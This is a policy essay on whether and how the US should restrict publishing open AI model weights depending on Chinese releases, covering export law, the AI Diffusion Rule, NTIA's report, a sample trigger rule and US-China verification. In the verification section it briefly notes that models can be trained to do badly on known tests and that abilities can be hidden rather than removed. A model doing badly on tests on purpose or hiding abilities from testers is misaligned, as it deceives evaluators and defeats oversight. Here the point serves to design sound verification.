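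A US limit can become less proportionate if the Chinese frontier closes. In the earlier example, the exploit writer did a net 2 units of harm for each month it was available, and the office assistant did 2 units of net good. Suppose a broad size threshold blocks one exploit writer and five assistants, while a capability test blocks only the exploit writer.

| Limit | Net benefit over 4 months | Net benefit over 12 months |
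|---|---|---|
| Capability test | +8 | +24 |
| Size threshold | −32 | −96 |

Lengthening the delay from 4 months to 12 triples both the benefit of a well-aimed limit and the harm of a badly aimed one. The numbers are invented, but any longer delay would increase both, as long as closure prolongs the benefits and harms of every model equally. A supporter of limits who cites Chinese closure should therefore want a narrower rule than before.

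What Chinese companies do has little effect on US legal authority. The exclusion for published software applies regardless of what Alibaba releases, and Congress would still have to pass something like the ENFORCE Act to give BIS clear power over open weights.

The First Amendment is a partial exception. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said that a government defending a restriction on speech must show that the harms are real and that the rule will relieve them "in a direct and material way". While anyone can download GLM-5.3, a developer forbidden to publish an equal model can argue that the rule does not relieve the harm. Opponents of the 1990s encryption controls made much the same point about foreign encryption products. A closed Chinese frontier would weaken that argument, but the government would still have to show a real danger and explain why a less restrictive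 measure, such as testing or removing one ability, would not be enough.

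## Policies that change when foreign release behaviour changes

If the case for a US limit is stronger when Chinese developers withhold their weights, Congress could write a limit that tightens when comparable foreign weights become scarce and loosens when they become available again. Such a rule needs a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that changes the policy when it is met.

A trigger policy specifies five things: what to observe (such as the test score of the best model anyone can download), the threshold, who decides whether it has been crossed, what happens then, and what would end the response. The June order to Anthropic specified only the response, so outsiders could not tell what had triggered it or what would end it.

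### Foreign-availability law

American export rules have long contained a trigger based on what foreigners supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, a section of the export regulations, explains how a company can get a control lifted because buyers can already get the same thing elsewhere. The company has to show four things:

- the item is available in fact to the country in question;
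- it comes from a source outside the United States;
- its quality is comparable to that of the American item;
- there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

BIS gathers evidence from industry, other departments and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary then decides whether foreign availability exists, within four months if a company requested the assessment. If the Secretary finds that it does, the control ends unless the president overrides the finding.

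Model weights would easily meet the quantity test, because a single download can be copied without limit. Under the availability test, an item counts as available to a country if someone produces it there, so a model that Alibaba kept on its own servers could still count as available to China. Chinese closure would therefore do little under this test to justify a control on exports to China, though it could justify one on exports to other countries.

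Most disputes would probably be about comparable quality. BIS looks at function, technological approach, performance and any attribute relevant to the control's purpose. If the purpose were to prevent cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 might be a better match for an American model than the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber capabilities.

BIS may also review an earlier finding of foreign availability and recommend a change in the control if it learns that the availability has ended. A presidential override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying country to end the availability. The president can extend the override by up to 12 months if the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control.

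Part 768 couldn't be applied to open weights as it stands. It covers only items controlled for national security purposes, and the regulations already exclude published software from control, so there is currently no control on open weights for it to lift. It also excludes encryption products that moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, so evidence of foreign products gave critics of the encryption controls no right to a review under this procedure. Part 768 also still cites the Export Administration Act as its authority, though Congress repealed most of that act in 2018.

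### A threshold that rises with open weights

The Biden administration's rule on closed weights tied its threshold to the best open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with a conditional exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners. The rule did not require a licence for open weights or add new restrictions on API access.

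The control started at 10²⁶ training operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, BIS believed that no model had yet reached the level for control but expected some to do so soon. The rule also exempted any closed model that had taken fewer operations to train than the most powerful published one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, from a trade law firm, confirms that this held even above 10²⁶. If *O* is the number of operations used to train the largest published model, then:

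control threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and *O*

If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported any closed model trained with fewer without a licence. The reasoning is that someone who can download a stronger model has little reason to steal a weaker one.

National Law Review describes the threshold as floating upwards. It could not fall, because nobody can unpublish weights. If Chinese developers had then stopped publishing weights, the threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁶ until someone else published a larger model. American training runs would have kept growing, so the rule would have covered more closed models each year without any official having to declare that the Chinese frontier had closed.

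The rule's weakness was that it measured training operations rather than how good a model was. By October 2026 the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no Chinese release that year would have moved the threshold, however good the model was. Lawyers also disagreed about how much further a company could train a published model before the rule controlled the result. WilmerHale put the limit at 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. National Law Review gave 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25%.

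The rule was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists it as defunct. The rule's text is a precedent for a threshold that moves with open releases, but not for limiting those releases. Even its security conditions for foreign data centres stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights.

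### Watching first and acting later

When the Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, it cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. After requesting public comments and receiving 332, NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, but also did not show that they would never be appropriate.

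NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. For each risk, officials would keep a list of indicators, a threshold for each and possible responses. An appendix gives the example of a person who uses a model to make a weapon. One indicator is how much expertise the person still needs, from a specialised doctorate to the knowledge of an average adult. Another is where they can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. The responsible agency would choose its response based on both indicators.

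The report's most useful idea for a trigger is the "policymaking runway", the time a government has to act between a capability's appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. NTIA warned that restrictions work best before a capability reaches any open model, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove. AISI and Epoch AI both measure this lag, and AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber skills in mid-2026. A procedure as slow as Part 768, with four months for a decision, would use up most or all of that time.

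NTIA proposed no numerical thresholds for open weights and warned that such thresholds go out of date. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA also said that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The report cites foreign behaviour mainly as a reason to doubt that limits would work, since the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict weights too.

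CAISI now does much of the testing that NTIA wanted. But the voluntary federal review excludes open models, so a bad result for an open model doesn't lead to any particular action.

### A sample rule

The following rule is hypothetical. It has a moving threshold, like the Diffusion Rule, but the threshold is based on a model's tested ability instead of the number of operations used to train it. The rule covers only cyberattacks.

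| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| What is observed | The cyberattack score of the best model that anyone can download from a foreign developer |
| Threshold | An American model passes a fixed danger level and also scores clearly higher than that foreign model |
| Who decides | CAISI tests both models after hostile fine-tuning and publishes the scores; the Commerce Department applies the rule |
| Response | The developer may sell hosted access but may not publish the weights |
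| Reversal | The hold ends when a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, or after 12 months unless Commerce publishes new evidence of danger |

Congress would probably have to authorise such a hold, and the hold would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. CAISI, which would do the testing, is part of the Commerce Department, so it would not be independent of the officials who apply the rule. Publishing the scores would at least let outsiders check whether a decision followed from them. Trust in Commerce's decisions is already low. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers criticised the department in November over its handling of suspected chip smuggling by a large Nvidia customer, though the department said it had followed proper procedure.

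The hold lasts for *T*, the delay until comparable weights are released elsewhere, up to the 12-month review. The hold lasts months while Chinese developers keep publishing their weights. If they stop, it gets longer without anyone changing the rule.

### What the rule would have done in 2026

Suppose that three American developers had each wanted to publish a model with the cyber skills of well-known closed ones, and that all three models were above the danger level.

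| American model's cyber skills | Ready to publish | Comparable foreign weights | Length of hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to Opus 4.6 | Mid-April | GLM-5.2, on 16 June | About two months |
| Equal to Mythos Preview | Mid-April | Arguably GLM-5.3, in August | About four months, or longer |
| Equal to GPT-6 Astra | September | None known by 3 December | Still on hold |

The first result relies on AISI's and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The second depends on which test is used. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos in Anthropic's test, but Mythos might have stayed on hold longer under a different one. This is a good reason to choose the tests before any developer has a model waiting.

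A simpler rule would bar American developers from publishing strong models while Alibaba is withholding its flagship. That rule would have taken effect in April, lapsed when Alibaba published a top-tier model on 13 August, and taken effect again in mid-November.

The Alibaba rule would have been too strict at first and too lax later. From 16 June to 13 August, it would have blocked the first American model even though people could already download an equally capable one from Z.ai. Between August and November, it would have let a developer publish the equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, although no downloadable Chinese model was nearly as good at cyberattacks.

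Counting several companies would not have prevented the false alarm in April. Z.ai was also keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed that spring. A rule that required two of the five leading developers to withhold a model would therefore have been triggered too, even though DeepSeek published V4 around the same time. Alibaba's decision would not have triggered the sample rule, which depends only on the best model people can download.

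If every Chinese developer stopped publishing in December 2026, GLM-5.3 might remain the best downloadable foreign model for cyberattacks. Americans could still publish anything no better than GLM-5.3, and stronger models above the danger level would stay on hold. The same would happen if GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 were merely late. That is reasonable for a rule about availability, since attackers can't download an unreleased model whatever the reason for the delay. But under such a rule, American chip controls could lengthen American release holds by slowing the Chinese models that would otherwise end them.

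### Objections to a trigger

*Tightening comes too late.* If the government waits for Chinese closure before it imposes a limit, American developers may already have published the weights it wants withheld. Suppose one of them publishes a model six months ahead of the best Chinese weights, and Chinese developers stop publishing a week later. A limit imposed then can't recall the model. The sample rule mostly avoids this problem because it holds a dangerous model until a comparable one is available. It still fails if testers miss an ability that users later bring out with better software or more training.

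*Frequent changes deter investment.* A company that spends a year building an open model wants to know whether it will be able to publish it. Under the sample rule, that depends partly on decisions in Beijing and Hangzhou. A developer could sell hosted access during a hold or publish a version without the restricted ability. These options would help the maker of a customer service model much more than a start-up whose customers want to run a strong coding model on their own machines. The start-up would have lost most of its lead by the time a Chinese company had published an equally good model.

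Policy without a trigger may not be stable either. The Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months and withdrew the order against Anthropic after 18 days. A trigger with a published formula would at least let developers estimate how long a hold on release might last.

*Beijing could steer American policy.* Under the Alibaba rule, it would only have to instruct Alibaba. Under the sample rule, Beijing could end a hold on an American model only by letting a Chinese company publish an equally capable one, so the American release would give it little new capability. Prolonging a hold would be easier, since officials would only have to delay Chinese releases. They might do this to keep American coding models off the market while Chinese companies sold hosted ones abroad. But they would have to restrain every leading Chinese developer, and Mistral or another foreign company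 could still end the hold. The 12-month review also limits what they could achieve.

*Partial closure is hard to classify.* If a rule depends on whether the Chinese frontier is closed, regulators must decide how to count late releases, small models and models with some abilities removed. They avoid that decision if the rule depends instead on the best test score of any downloadable model. A late release leaves that score unchanged for longer, and a small model raises it only as far as its ability allows.

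Hosted models are harder for the sample rule to handle. If a careless Chinese company rents a dangerous model to anyone who pays, attackers can use it even though nobody can download it. The rule would still treat the ability as unavailable and keep the American model on hold, with little effect on those attackers. Officials could count a hosted model as available if testers could open an account anonymously and carry out attacks without being stopped. But a provider can change its safeguards overnight, so that finding might not stay true for as long as a finding that a model's weights can be downloaded.

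### Danger alone, or danger and scarcity

The remaining objection is that what Chinese companies publish should not matter. On this view, the government should block the release of models that are too dangerous and let developers publish the rest. A rule based on danger alone would need no trigger tied to foreign behaviour.

The danger-only rule and the sample rule disagree about just one kind of model.

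| American model | Comparable foreign weights exist | No comparable foreign weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger level | Both rules allow release | Both rules allow release |
| Above the danger level | Danger-only rule blocks; sample rule allows | Both rules block |

Blocking that kind of model prevents little harm and takes little from most users, since everyone can download the foreign equivalent. It mainly hurts those who can't or won't run Chinese software, such as the Pentagon.

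The choice then depends on how often testers misjudge whether two models are comparable. Suppose they judge that ten dangerous American models have foreign equals, but two are better and no foreign model matches them for four months. If each of those two does a net 2 units of harm per month, like the exploit writer in the earlier example, allowing all ten causes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 units of harm. Blocking all ten avoids that harm but takes the other eight away from people who can't use Chinese models. The danger-only rule is better if those people lose less than 2 units per model on average.

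If closure lengthened the delay to 12 months, the two mistakes would cause 48 units of harm, and the break-even loss would rise to 6 units per model. Chinese closure therefore makes it riskier to exempt a dangerous American model on the grounds that a foreign one seems comparable.

The danger-only rule also stops American developers from adding to the gradual rise in what downloadable models can do, which OpenAI's researchers warned about. But the sample rule is easier to defend in court while Chinese weights are available, because the government can show that each hold keeps something from attackers.

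A government could use both rules, judging some models on danger alone and also considering foreign availability for others. Danger alone should decide whether to block a model that can guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen, because few users have a legitimate need for it and one mistaken release could be catastrophic. Many customers have ordinary uses for strong coding models that can also write exploits, so foreign availability could reasonably count for these models up to some higher level of danger. Chinese closure would change what an American developer may publish only in this second group.

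### Could restraint be mutual?

NTIA wrote that how well limits on weights work depends largely on international alignment. If either China or the United States withholds a dangerous model and a company in the other country then publishes an equal one, withholding the first has achieved little.

Whether two governments could sustain mutual restraint depends on what each gains by publishing alone. In a hypothetical example, each country gains 3 units of safety if both withhold a dangerous model, because the model's capabilities stay out of criminals' hands. A country that publishes alone gains 2 units of influence from the users it wins. If both publish, they share the users and gain 1 unit of influence each.

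| | China publishes | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States publishes** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **United States withholds** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

If each government expects the other to withhold, it does best by withholding too, which is worth 3 units, against 2 for publishing alone. If it expects the other to publish, it does better by publishing, which is worth 1 unit, against 0 for withholding alone. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on whether each government trusts the other to withhold. If publishing alone were worth 4 units, each side would gain by publishing whatever the other did, and neither would withhold. Mutual limits are therefore plausible for models whose release would frighten both governments, but unlikely for ordinary models like Qwen, which win many users and do little harm.

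Under the sample rule, Chinese restraint would lead to American restraint even without an agreement. When Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' cyber skills in November, they left fewer comparable open weights available than there would otherwise have been. The rule would therefore keep some American models on hold for longer. If China adopted the same rule, neither country's developers could be the first to publish a model that passed the danger level, unless a review cleared it. A developer in a third country could still end the hold in both countries by publishing an equally capable model.

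A danger-only rule would send a clearer signal in one respect, because the United States would withhold dangerous models regardless of what China did. But it would give Beijing less to gain from restraint, since Chinese companies could keep publishing dangerous models and win users while American companies waited. Neither rule would have much influence on a company like Alibaba if it was withholding models to make money.

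Suspicion would be hard to avoid, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government is withholding a model to protect the public or saving it for its spies. An agreement about publication would not remove that suspicion, since both governments could still use unpublished models in secret. Chinese officials were already worried that Washington might use Mythos against them, and a promise not to publish it would not have reassured them. They might also suspect that the United States, whose best models are closed anyway, was asking China to give up its main advantage with foreign users. A proposal limited to a few dangerous abilities would be easier to accept than one covering all frontier weights.

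The United States and China have a forum where they could discuss mutual limits on releasing weights, though neither government is publicly known to have proposed any. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in September the two countries set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

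Part 768 offers a partial legal model for such talks, because it lets the president keep a control for a limited time while negotiating with the foreign supplier. But its reward for cooperation suits allies better than rivals. Once a country agrees to stop supplying the item, BIS lifts the licence requirement for exporting it there. Applied to model weights, this rule could let China get American models without a licence in return for withholding its own.

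### How each side could check

An open-weight release is easier to monitor than most of what an AI agreement might cover. Inspectors would have to enter data centres to find out what a company was training, but anyone can see when weights appear on Hugging Face. Testers in either country could download the model and run it on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as dangerous. If they shared their test questions in advance, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn what to look for. Each side could instead keep its questions secret and exchange only the results, with a procedure for retesting a model when the results differed. Both would need to fine-tune the model before testing it, since a developer might have hidden an ability instead of removing it.

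A government could also cheat through someone else, for example by passing weights to an anonymous uploader. Outsiders can sometimes trace a model's origin, as they did when they recognised Llama's structure in Yi-34B. But matching a file to a Chinese or American company wouldn't show whether the company had published it, an employee had leaked it or a hacker had stolen it. A government could use the incident channel to report a theft before the other side took it for a deliberate release. Private transfers to a friendly government would be much harder to detect.

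Even perfect detection would come after the weights were public, so an agreement would also have to require advance notice. Each government could promise, for example, to tell the other 30 days before a developer published any model above an agreed score. China's interim registration requirement may already give Beijing some of the information it would need. Washington could not reliably give such notice, because American developers can publish open models without telling the government first.
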